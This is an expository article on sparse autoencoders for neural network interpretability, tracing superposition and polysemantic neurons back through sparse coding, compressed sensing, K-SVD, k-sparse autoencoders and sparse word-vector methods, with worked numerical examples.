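# From superposition theory to sparse autoencoders in neural network interpretability

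## Features, neurons and the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the list of numbers that the larger network computes at some point and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person could name, such as Arabic script or the front of a car. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out what a trained network computes by examining its internal parts. It became one of the field's main tools after two papers in the autumn of 2023.

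### Neurons, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant (a bias) to each result and passes each result through a simple function. The most important function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry in the resulting list is a neuron. The whole list, for one input at one place in the network, is called an activation. It is a vector with one dimension per neuron in the layer.

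Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts the next one. Each token starts out as a vector, called its embedding. Attention layers then move information between tokens, while MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons in the ordinary sense, process each token's vector separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these parts as connected by a residual stream, which holds one vector per token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers.

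Layers read from and write to the residual stream by matrix multiplication, so one could rotate the whole stream, rotate the matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean anything. The stream also carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so, as Elhage and colleagues point out, by layer 25 of a 50-layer model the preceding neurons outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one.

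MLP neurons look like a better bet, since ReLU acts on each of them separately and so gives their axes a special role.

### Polysemantic neurons

The obvious way to interpret a network is to label its neurons and follow the weights between them. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues tried this in *Zoom In* (2020) on InceptionV1, an image classifier, and it often worked. They found neurons that detect curves at particular angles, and the weights leading into those neurons had the shape of the curve.

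They also found that neuron 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share a visual property, such as roundness, the researchers generated images that made the neuron respond strongly. The images showed cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element that would explain all of them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single thing is called monosemantic.

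Polysemantic neurons make both activations and weights hard to interpret. When a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is active, its value doesn't show which one the image contains. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine one by one. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small transformer that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

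The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that neurons could also be polysemantic without superposition, if every feature had its own perpendicular direction but those directions were rotated away from the neuron axes.

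Bricken and colleagues found another cause of polysemanticity after trying to prevent it by training models in which very few neurons were active at once. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. The training loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 in that case and 1/3 in the others, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the correct token always gets a probability of 1/2, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

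Researchers still disagree about how much this undermines interpreting a network neuron by neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference) reports that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of units for tracing a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. Although the cat-and-car neuron is still polysemantic, this result weakens the argument that one must abandon neurons to get a short list of relevant parts.

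### Features as directions

The usual candidate to replace the neuron as the unit of analysis is the feature, a property of the input that the network itself represents. The working assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed combination of neurons, and that how far the activation extends along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. The whole activation is then approximately the sum of the feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. A single neuron corresponds to a direction along one axis of this space.

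Olah and colleagues proposed this as a speculative claim, and it remains an assumption, though it has support. Bricken and colleagues cite the earlier finding that one can do arithmetic on word vectors, and many later cases of interpretable directions. They also allow that some features may need more than one dimension, in which case a list of single directions would describe them badly.

### The basic sparse autoencoder

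Suppose the assumption holds. The directions are still unknown, and so is the strength of each feature on any given input. A sparse autoencoder estimates both from activations alone, without anyone naming the features beforehand. It has two parts:

z = ReLU(Ux + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is an activation with n dimensions. The encoder, the first line, turns x into z, a list of m nonnegative numbers called latents. The decoder, the second line, multiplies each latent by its own column of D, then adds the results and a constant vector c to give the reconstruction x̂. The columns of D form the dictionary, which is overcomplete when m is larger than n. Often m is much larger. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons.

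A latent is a hidden unit of the autoencoder. Many papers call latents "features", which implies that they match something the network represents, but that needs separate evidence.

Training adjusts U, D, b and c, while the network under study stays fixed, so as to make the following loss small over a great many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The left term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The right term is the L1 penalty, and its coefficient λ sets how much each unit of latent value adds to the loss.

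Without the penalty, a large dictionary would be useless. An autoencoder with two latents per neuron, one for the positive part of the neuron's value and one for the negative part, could copy every activation perfectly while revealing nothing new. The penalty discourages the autoencoder from having many latents active at once. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes only in jumps, so gradient descent (the procedure that trains networks by small steps) cannot use it. They instead penalise the sum of the latents, which changes smoothly. They adopted this penalty from earlier work on sparse coding.

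Doubling a column of D and halving its latent halves that latent's penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) fixes the length of every dictionary direction. It also uses the same directions for encoding and decoding, so that U is the transpose of D, and leaves out the constant c. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the form with a separate encoder and decoder as the basic framework.

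An example small enough to do by hand has two dimensions and three latents. Let the dictionary directions, each of length 1, be

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8).

Suppose the rows of U are these same three directions, every entry of b is −0.2, c is zero and λ is 0.1. The activation to encode is x = (2, 0.5).

Multiplying x by each row of U gives 2, −0.8 and −1.6. Adding the biases gives 1.8, −1.0 and −1.8. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so z = (1.8, 0, 0), with one active latent. The reconstruction is 1.8 × d₁ = (1.8, 0). It differs from x by 0.2 in one coordinate and 0.5 in the other, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The penalty is 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18, so the loss is 0.29 + 0.18 = 0.47.

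We can keep the dictionary but change the encoder by setting the biases to zero and replacing the rows for d₁ and d₂ with (1, 0.75) and (0, 1.25). The same activation then gives z = (2.375, 0.625, 0), and the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0.5). This removes the error, but a second latent is now active and the sum of the latents is larger.

| Latents z | Active | Squared error | Sum of z | Loss, λ = 0.1 | Loss, λ = 0.5 |
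|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.47 | 1.19 |
| (2.375, 0.625, 0) | 2 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.30 | 1.50 |

The exact reconstruction has the smaller loss when the coefficient λ is below about 0.24, and the sparser, less accurate one has the smaller loss above that. The activation is the same in the last two columns, so the number of latents it appears to contain depends on the λ chosen by the person training the autoencoder.

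### Sparsity and fidelity

The standard measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. In the example, one or two latents were active on each input. When L0 is low, a person has fewer active latents to examine for each input. Fidelity is how well the reconstruction can replace the activation, and squared error measures it directly.

Reducing L0 tends to increase the reconstruction error. With a given dictionary, the best reconstruction from six directions is never worse than the best from five, because the sixth can be left at zero. Limiting the reconstruction to fewer latents can therefore only keep the error the same or raise it. Cunningham and colleagues found that their dictionaries with a larger coefficient did reconstruct less accurately. Neither a low error nor a low L0 means much alone, so a fair comparison of two autoencoders uses their errors at the same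 L0.

Squared error treats all directions alike, but a small error along a direction that later layers depend on may matter more than a large one along a direction they ignore. So researchers also replace the real activation with its reconstruction, run the network, and measure how much worse its predictions become. They usually compare this with the effect of setting the activation to zero. If a model's loss is 3.00 normally, 4.00 with the layer zeroed and 3.21 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder has recovered 79% of what the layer contributed.

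The three losses are invented, but Bricken and colleagues do report 79% for their main autoencoder, which has 4,096 latents. An autoencoder with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. They warn against reading too much into such percentages, which seems fair, because they expect a long tail of rare features, so that each further portion of the loss takes more and more latents to explain. The percentage also doesn't measure whether the latents make sense to a person.

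The same researchers looked for a single number that would identify the best autoencoder. They tried choosing the one that describes the data with the least total information, but this measure did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Some runs with hundreds of latents active per input, for example, scored better than sparser ones. The researchers instead used several signals together, including the reconstruction error, how often each latent fired, and whether the latents made sense on inspection.

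### The main steps, 1996 to 2026

Shi and colleagues trace the mathematical origins of the sparse autoencoder to sparse coding and compressed sensing. Shu and colleagues describe the stages of its use on language models up to 2024.

- 1996: Bruno Olshausen and David Field publish their work on sparse coding, which rebuilds natural images from a few elements of a learned dictionary.
- 2003 to 2006: David Donoho, Michael Elad, Emmanuel Candès and others prove when one can recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries.
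- 2020: Olah and colleagues describe the cat-and-car neuron and propose superposition as the cause of such neurons.
- 2021: Zeyu Yun and colleagues fit one sparse dictionary to all the residual-stream layers of a language model.
- 2022: Researchers at the AI company Anthropic show superposition arising in toy networks when features are rare; Lee Sharkey and colleagues then try sparse autoencoders as a way to undo it.
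- 2023: Cunningham and colleagues in September and Bricken and colleagues in October report interpretable latents from small language models.
- 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI train sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, while the gated, TopK and JumpReLU designs change how the autoencoder enforces sparsity.
- 2025: Google DeepMind gives sparse autoencoder research a lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks.
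- 2026: Korznikov and colleagues find that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common tests.

Some of these steps followed from an earlier argument, and others came from trying a change and measuring what happened. Finding interpretable directions with a sparse, overcomplete dictionary is evidence for the theory if the theory predicted them, but it is much weaker evidence if people adjusted the recipe until the directions looked interpretable.

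## Sparse coding of images and recovery of sparse signals, 1996 to 2013

The loss used to train a sparse autoencoder, a squared error plus a penalty on active latents, goes back to a 1996 model of vision. Over the following decade, researchers in signal processing showed when a sparse code is unique and how to compute it. None of this work was about interpreting neural networks.

### Sparse coding and the visual cortex

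Simple cells are neurons at an early stage of visual processing in the brain. Each one responds to a particular pattern of light, called its receptive field. These patterns cover a small part of the visual field (localized), follow one angle (oriented) and pick out detail at one scale (bandpass). In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tested an explanation for these properties. They proposed that any natural image can be described with a few elements from a large set, and that the elements of a code that exploits this will look like simple-cell receptive fields.

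Earlier attempts had used principal components analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. On small image patches it gives patterns that spread over the whole patch, and most don't resemble any known receptive field. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which don't capture lines and edges. Olshausen and Field point out that images with scrambled phases have the same pairwise statistics as natural images and give components that look identical to theirs.

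Their own method represents an image patch x as Dz, where each column of D is itself a small image and z holds the coefficients. It minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ S(zᵢ/σ)

where σ sets the scale of the coefficients and S is a cost that favors a few large coefficients over many moderate ones. They tried −exp(−u²), log(1 + u²) and |u|, and all three gave similar results. The last is the L1 penalty.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. First it holds D fixed and finds the best z for each patch, by changing each coefficient at the rate

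dᵢ·x − Σⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ) zⱼ − (λ/σ) S′(zᵢ/σ)

until the coefficients settle. The first term is the match between the image and column i. The sum subtracts whatever the active columns already account for, so columns that overlap compete to explain the same part of the image. The last term pulls the coefficient towards zero. Then the algorithm holds the coefficients fixed and moves each column a little towards the remaining error, in proportion to how active that column was.

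Olshausen and Field first ran this on artificial images built from known sparse components, including overlapping ones, and it found the components. They then took ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 pixels square, and trained 192 columns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels. The columns started at random values and settled after about 400,000 patches. (With 256 pixels to a patch, this dictionary was not overcomplete by a plain pixel count, though the method allows for it.)

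The vast majority of the learned columns were localized, oriented and bandpass. On average, they had a spatial-frequency bandwidth of 1.1 octaves and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. The corresponding figures for recorded simple cells are about 1.5 octaves and about 2. Olshausen and Field call this reasonably similar, which is fair for the bandwidth, but the learned patterns are noticeably less elongated.

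This is a good example of theory coming before the result, since the objective has no term for edges or orientation. The result establishes less about the brain. Olshausen and Field claimed that sparseness and accurate reconstruction are sufficient to produce such receptive fields, but acknowledged that several other algorithms with similar principles might produce them too. Their model also left out direction selectivity and the behaviour of neurons at later stages.

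A year later, in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, Olshausen and Field (1997) studied dictionaries with more columns than the input has effective dimensions. The columns overlap, and a sparse code uses only those needed to represent a given image. A unit's response therefore depends on which other units could represent the image instead, and is no longer a purely linear function of the input. Olshausen and Field suggested that this could explain the weak nonlinearities physiologists had observed in simple cells.

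Applying this method to language models reverses the role of neurons. In the visual model, the coefficients stand for neurons, so the neurons are the sparse factors and the pixels are the mixture. A sparse autoencoder instead treats the neurons' activations as the mixture and decomposes them into sparse factors. The success of the visual model therefore gives no direct reason to expect that artificial neurons are mixtures of something simpler. That needed a separate argument, which the toy models of 2022 supplied.

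### Recovering a sparse vector from few measurements

Now suppose that x and D are known and z is not. If x has n entries and z has m, with m larger than n, then x = Dz has infinitely many solutions, and the equation alone is not enough to identify the right one. Compressed sensing is the theory of when knowing that z is sparse is enough.

The three directions from the earlier worked example, (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), illustrate this. Entries of z may now also be negative. If the true vector is z = (0, 2, 0), then x = (−1.2, 1.6), but every vector of the form (1.2t, 2 + t, t) gives the same x. We can choose among them by taking the one with the smallest sum of absolute values (L1) or the one with the smallest sum of squares.

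| Quantity minimised | Solution | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values | (0, 2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| Squares | (−0.70, 1.42, −0.58) | 2.70 | 2.84 |

The L1 solution is the true vector. Moving t below zero shrinks the second entry but enlarges the other two by 2.2 times as much, and moving t above zero enlarges all three, so either change increases the L1 norm. Replacing one large entry with several moderate ones lowers the sum of squares, so minimizing that sum makes every entry nonzero.

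The same difference appears when the sum is a penalty in a loss. Consider a single coefficient a that should match a value v, with a penalty weight of 1. Minimising (a − v)² + |a| gives a = 0 when v is 0.3 and a = 1.5 when v is 2. With a² as the penalty, the answers are 0.15 and 1. The squared penalty's pull weakens as a coefficient approaches zero, so it never brings a small coefficient all the way to zero. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard at every size, so it can do this, but it also reduces coefficients that should be large, which is why 2 became 1.5. Sparse autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty have the same error, known as shrinkage.

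In *Robust Uncertainty Principles*, Candès, Romberg and Tao (2004) compared minimising L1 with minimising L0, here the number of nonzero entries in a signal. The signals were measured through their Fourier coefficients, which give the strengths of their component frequencies. When the signal's length is a prime number, any 2k of these coefficients determine a signal with k nonzero entries. But finding that signal by search means trying every possible set of positions for the nonzero entries. A signal of about 100 entries, 25 of them nonzero, has roughly 2.4 × 10²³ such sets.

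Minimising L1 instead is a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Candès and colleagues proved that it finds the same answer with very high probability if at least a constant times k log m frequencies are measured, chosen at random. In their simulations it succeeded more than half the time with four measurements per nonzero entry, and more than 90% of the time with eight.

According to *Compressive sensing* (2008), the idea of recovering sparse signals this way dates to 1986, when Fadil Santosa and William Symes first expressed it. The theory began with a surprising result that Candès and colleagues describe. They had sampled a medical test image along only 22 lines in frequency space, and a closely related method rebuilt it exactly. They then set out to explain why.

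*Compressed Sensing* (Donoho, 2006) reached a similar figure for vectors that are only approximately sparse. About k log m measurements allow a reconstruction comparable to one made by knowing the k largest entries in advance. Each measurement combines all the entries, and most random combinations work about equally well. *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections* (Candès and Tao, 2004) showed that, in general, no other set of the same number of measurements can give higher accuracy.

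A common, slightly sharper form of the requirement is that n should be roughly k log(m/k), up to a constant factor. The logarithm comes from the number of sets of k positions that the measurements must distinguish, which grows roughly as (m/k) to the power k. *An Introduction To Compressive Sampling* (Candès and Wakin, 2008) gives the example of a one-megapixel image with 25,000 nonzero coefficients in a basis of wavelets (localized wave patterns), which L1 minimisation recovers exactly from 96,000 measurements. The formula with a natural logarithm and a constant of 1 gives about 92,000.

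These guarantees have limits that matter for neural networks. In the three-direction example, L1 recovers any vector with one nonzero entry but returns (−2.4, 0, 0) instead of (0, 2, 2). Some sets of measurements also miss the signal entirely. Candès and colleagues give the example of evenly spaced spikes, whose Fourier coefficients are zero except at evenly spaced frequencies. Measuring every frequency except those would give only zeros.

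Real signals are also noisy and only roughly sparse. For these, Candès and Wakin use the restricted isometry property, which requires D to nearly preserve the length of every sufficiently sparse vector. Two clearly different sparse vectors then can't produce almost the same x. Random matrices usually satisfy this property, but a language model's feature directions are neither drawn at random nor known beforehand.

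### Learning the dictionary

When D is also unknown, one has to estimate it from many examples of x, as Olshausen and Field did. Signal processing researchers developed faster methods for this. The best known became K-SVD, by Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein, which also alternates between two steps.

With the dictionary fixed, K-SVD finds a code with at most k nonzero entries for each signal, usually by orthogonal matching pursuit. This greedy method repeatedly picks the column closest to what remains of the signal, refits the coefficients of all the columns chosen so far, and subtracts the new fit from the signal. K-SVD then updates the columns one at a time. For each column, it takes only the signals that use it, subtracts the contributions of all the other columns, and finds the single direction, with one coefficient per signal, that best fits what is left. A singular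 value decomposition (a standard matrix factorisation, and the "SVD" in the name) gives the direction and the coefficients together.

Each step is sensible, but the combined problem has many local optima, and the procedure may stop at a poor one. Even the best-fitting dictionary may not be the true one. If D and z fit the data, so do DR and R⁻¹z for any invertible matrix R. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because R⁻¹z would usually have many nonzero entries. The exceptions only reorder or rescale the columns of D, and no amount of data can rule them out.

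Two levels of uniqueness are involved. With a known dictionary, the relevant quantity is its coherence μ, the largest overlap between two different columns of length 1. A representation with k nonzero entries is the unique sparsest one if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

and L1 minimisation then finds it. Some papers print this bound, which is due to Donoho and Elad, without the factor of one half, but it is necessary. The three directions above have μ = 0.6, so the correct bound allows one nonzero entry and the misprinted one would allow two, and we have just seen (0, 2, 2) and (−2.4, 0, 0) give the same x.

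Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein gave conditions under which the data determine an unknown dictionary up to the order and scale of its columns. Every signal must use k columns, and any 2k columns must be linearly independent. For every choice of k columns, the data must include at least k + 1 signals that use exactly those columns, and the signals must have no linear dependencies other than those forced by the columns they share. If k is 2, for example, the signals that use columns 1 and 2 lie in one plane and those that use columns 1 and 3 lie in another. The two planes meet only along column 1, which determines that column up to scale.

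For a dictionary of 100 columns with four in use at a time, the argument needs nearly 20 million signals, because there are 3.9 million possible combinations. Natural data also won't contain every combination. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary may well be identifiable without them, but they don't guarantee that a dictionary learned from a language model is the right one. Analyses of sparse autoencoders returned to this problem from 2024 onwards.

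### From iterative inference to a trained encoder

All these methods solve a small optimisation problem for every input, which is slow for millions of inputs. The alternative is to train a function that maps x directly to z.

One standard way of solving the L1 problem, iterative thresholding, shows what such a function might look like. It starts from z = 0 and repeatedly replaces z with

shrink(z + s Dᵀ(x − Dz))

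where s is a step size and "shrink" moves each entry towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If coefficients can't be negative, the first step is simply ReLU(s Dᵀx − threshold). This has exactly the form of the sparse autoencoder's encoder, ReLU(Ux + b), with particular weights and a negative bias. The later steps do what the encoder leaves out, which is to subtract what other columns have already explained.

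In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) credit the idea of a trained encoder to 2010 work by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun and by Koray Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, who trained a nonlinear function to predict sparse codes. Gregor and LeCun's version used a small, fixed number of thresholding steps with learned weights. An autoencoder learns both the encoder and the dictionary from the reconstruction error, without computing the exact codes.

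An encoder that keeps only the columns with the highest dot products with x is less accurate when columns overlap. For example, if the columns are d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0, 0.8), and x = 2d₁ + 0.5d₂ = (2, 0.5, 0), the dot products are 2, 0.5 and 1.2. Keeping the two highest selects d₁ and d₃, even though x was made from d₁ and d₂. Orthogonal matching pursuit also selects d₁ first, but then subtracts 2d₁, which leaves (0, 0.5, 0). This remainder has no overlap with d₃, so the method correctly selects d₂ next.

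An encoder with its own learned weights could solve this example, because three independent columns in three dimensions have an exact inverse. No such inverse exists when there are more columns than dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in k to recover every combination of k nonzero features, while sparse optimisation can do so with a number linear in k, up to a logarithmic factor. For 20 active features, the linear map would need roughly 400 dimensions and sparse optimisation a modest multiple of 20. The quadratic figure doesn't apply directly to a sparse autoencoder's encoder, because its ReLU removes some small false signals, but the encoder still has only one pass to separate overlapping features.

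Makhzani and Frey worked out when one pass is enough. Suppose the true coefficients are positive, the largest is z₁ and the smallest of the k nonzero ones is zₖ. Interference from the other active columns can lower a true column's score by at most kμz₁, so every true column scores at least zₖ − kμz₁. An absent column receives only interference and scores at most kμz₁. The k highest scores therefore belong to the true columns as long as

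kμ ≤ zₖ / (2z₁)

The bound for a single pass depends on the sizes of the coefficients, unlike the earlier uniqueness bound. With a coherence of 0.01, both bounds allow 50 active columns if the coefficients are equal. If the largest coefficient is five times the smallest, a single pass is guaranteed to work for at most 10 active columns, while L1 minimisation is still guaranteed to work for 50. These are worst-case figures, and either method may do much better in practice, but they suggest that a single pass has most trouble with weak features that occur alongside strong ones.

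### The k-sparse autoencoder

Earlier networks often encouraged sparsity by penalising each hidden unit that was active on more than a target fraction of the training data. Makhzani and Frey point out that this makes each unit rarely active but doesn't guarantee that any particular input has a sparse code. If each of 1,000 units is active 2% of the time, the average input activates 20 of them, but some inputs could activate 200.

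Their k-sparse autoencoder sets the number of nonzero entries directly. It computes Dᵀx + b, keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and multiplies by D to get the reconstruction. Training minimises squared error alone and changes only the weights of the units that were kept. Because there is no L1 penalty, the method avoids the shrinkage that such a penalty causes. It needs only matrix multiplication and sorting, whereas K-SVD computes a matrix factorisation for every column it updates. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) cites this design as a forerunner of the TopK autoencoder for language models.

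The k-sparse autoencoder also had a problem that later sparse autoencoders shared. When k was small, the units that happened to be selected early in training kept being selected, while the others received no updates and stayed dead. To prevent this, Makhzani and Frey started with a large k, such as 100, and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training. This was a practical fix that their theorem did not require.

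They judged the result by classification. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained 1,000 hidden units without labels and then fitted a simple classifier to the codes. It misclassified 1.35% of test images with k = 25, 1.54% with k = 40 and 2.10% with k = 10, compared with 1.60% for the best competing autoencoder and 7.20% for raw pixels. The units learned small fragments of strokes when k was large and longer strokes when it was smaller. At k = 10 the patterns were so global that they no longer divided a digit into parts. When the researchers fine-tuned whole networks on the labels, the advantage disappeared, and a deep network built from dropout autoencoders had a lower error rate than theirs (0.85% against 0.97%).

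Makhzani and Frey also argue that, because the reconstruction error falls towards zero in training, the encoder must be finding the right columns and the learned dictionary must have low coherence. This doesn't follow, because a different set of columns, or a different dictionary, might rebuild the input equally well. They did not compare their encoder's codes with those of an iterative solver on the same dictionary, so the experiments don't measure how much accuracy they lost by encoding in a single pass.

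The k-sparse autoencoder, trained on 8 × 8 patches of natural images, learned localized, oriented filters much like those Olshausen and Field found in 1996. It encoded each patch in a single pass, whereas their method had to run an optimisation for every patch.

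## Sparse dictionaries for word vectors and transformers, 2012 to 2021

Sparse coding came to language research through word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents one word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn these vectors from large collections of text, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. Differences between vectors also carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

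The individual coordinates are much harder to interpret. As with the residual stream, rotating the whole space changes nothing that matters to training. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov and Reif, 2016) notes that the axes typically have no meaning, and that finding meaningful directions can be a goal in itself.

### Making the coordinates readable

Sparse coding gives each word a new list of coordinates, most of them zero. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012) developed an early version in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, factorising a table of how often words occur together into sparse, nonnegative parts. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) explain that nonnegative values might help interpretation because people describe a thing by a few properties it has. For example, someone describing Pittsburgh might mention its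 bridges but not its lack of a Statue of Liberty.

These researchers used the word intrusion test, which came from work on topic models, to measure whether a coordinate means anything to a person. The experimenter takes the four words with the highest values on a coordinate and adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the bottom half on that coordinate but in the top tenth on some other one. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity". A judge who tries to pick out the intruder by guessing at random is right 20% of the time.

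In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015) used an L1 penalty to convert existing word vectors into longer, sparse ones. Their 300-dimensional GloVe vectors became vectors with 3,000 coordinates, 91% of them zero. Across four sets of word vectors, judges found the intruder 71% of the time, compared with 57% for the original coordinates. The GloVe vectors' average score on seven language tasks also rose from 76.2 to 79.4, although the classifiers now had ten times as many weights to fit. The new vectors are sparse only relative to their length, since the average word still has about 270 nonzero coordinates, compared with 300 before.

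SPINE replaced the optimisation for each word with a trained autoencoder. It has the same encoder and decoder equations as the basic sparse autoencoder, except that its ReLU stops at 1. Its loss adds two penalties to the squared error:

Σₕ max(0, z̄ₕ − 0.15)² and the average over words of Σₕ zₕ(1 − zₕ)

Here z̄ₕ is the mean value of latent h over all words. The first penalty keeps that mean low, but a latent with a value of 0.15 on every word would satisfy it. The second penalty rules this out because it is zero only when every latent is exactly 0 or 1. Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty, but making the latents equally coherent required a coefficient so large that the reconstruction became poor.

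With 1,000 latents, judges found the intruder 68% of the time for SPINE on GloVe and 75% on word2vec. The original coordinates scored 23% and 26%, barely above chance. The method of Faruqui and colleagues scored 28% and 42%, down from 71% in its own test. Much of that drop probably comes from the choice of coordinates. Faruqui and colleagues had tested the 25 with the highest variance in each set of vectors, while Subramanian and colleagues drew 300 of the 1,000 at random. The comparison also favored SPINE because its designers had tuned it on an automatic measure of coherence, while the earlier method used the settings that did best on word similarity.

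The test behind all these numbers uses only the four highest-ranking words, so a coordinate can pass while responding to unrelated words at lower values. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a code is useful. With 2,000 or more latents, SPINE became even more interpretable, but its vectors did much worse on language tasks.

### Why an ambiguous word's vector is a sum

These methods all assume that a word vector is a sum of meaningful parts. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, gave a reason to expect this for words with several senses. "Tie" can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening. Suppose someone labelled every occurrence in the training text with its sense, and each sense then got its own vector. The claim is that the ordinary vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of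 these:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

with nonnegative weights.

The argument rests on a simple model of how text arises. Each short window of text has a hidden vector c, called its discourse, which represents what the text is about. The model draws c from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, then draws each word in the window independently with probability

P(w | c) = exp(c·v(w)) / Z(c)

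so the likeliest words are those whose vectors point the same way as c. Z(c) makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the proof assumes that it is close to a constant times exp(‖c‖²).

One can estimate c from a single word w, and the estimate is then a fixed matrix times v(w). One can also estimate it from all the words in the window, which gives another fixed matrix times the sum of their vectors. Averaged over every window that contains w, the second estimate must equal the first. Rearranging gives

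v(w) ≈ A × (average of the word vectors in windows containing w)

where the matrix A is the same for every word.

To derive the claim about senses, suppose "tie" means clothing in 60% of its windows and a drawn match in the other 40%. The average over all its windows is then 0.6 times the clothing average plus 0.4 times the match average. Multiplying by A preserves weighted sums, so v(tie) ≈ 0.6 v(tie₁) + 0.4 v(tie₂).

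Arora and colleagues tested both steps by fitting A on two-thirds of the vocabulary and using it to predict the vectors of the remaining words from their contexts. The average cosine similarity between predicted and actual vectors was 0.94 to 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Without A, it was about 0.58.

To test the claim about senses, they made artificial ambiguous words. They picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with one new token throughout the text, and trained vectors for the new tokens. This is a good test because the true sense vectors are known. With ten pairs, the learned GloVe vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the similarity was still 0.77.

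For real ambiguous words, the researchers built sense vectors from the definitions and example sentences in WordNet, a lexical database. Word vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.76 with the closest combination of their sense vectors, compared with about 0.1 for the closest combination of three random directions in 300 dimensions. But a definition's vector should be fairly close to the vector of the word it defines whether or not word vectors are combinations of sense vectors, so I would give more weight to the results for artificial words.

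### Atoms of discourse

The parts of the vector for "tie" can't be recovered from their sum alone, because infinitely many sets of vectors have the same sum. Arora and colleagues therefore decomposed all the words together. The clothing sense of "tie" should share a direction with "shoe" and "jacket", so a limited dictionary of directions shared by all words should include it. They looked for m unit vectors, which they called atoms of discourse, such that each word vector is a combination of at most k atoms plus a small error.

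Arora et al. used K-SVD on 300-dimensional word vectors trained on 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with about 2,000 atoms and at most five atoms per word (k = 5). The theory did not determine the number of atoms or k. When they merged the results of runs from different random starts and removed duplicates, about 2,000 atoms remained. When they allowed more than five atoms per word, some coefficients were too small to distinguish from noise. They discarded about 100 atoms that seemed meaningless, either because very many words used them or because no word vectors were close to them.

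The five atoms for "tie" and for "spring" had these among their nearest words:

| "tie" | "spring" |
|---|---|
| trousers, blouse, waistcoat | beginning, until, months |
| season, teams, winning | dampers, brakes, suspension |
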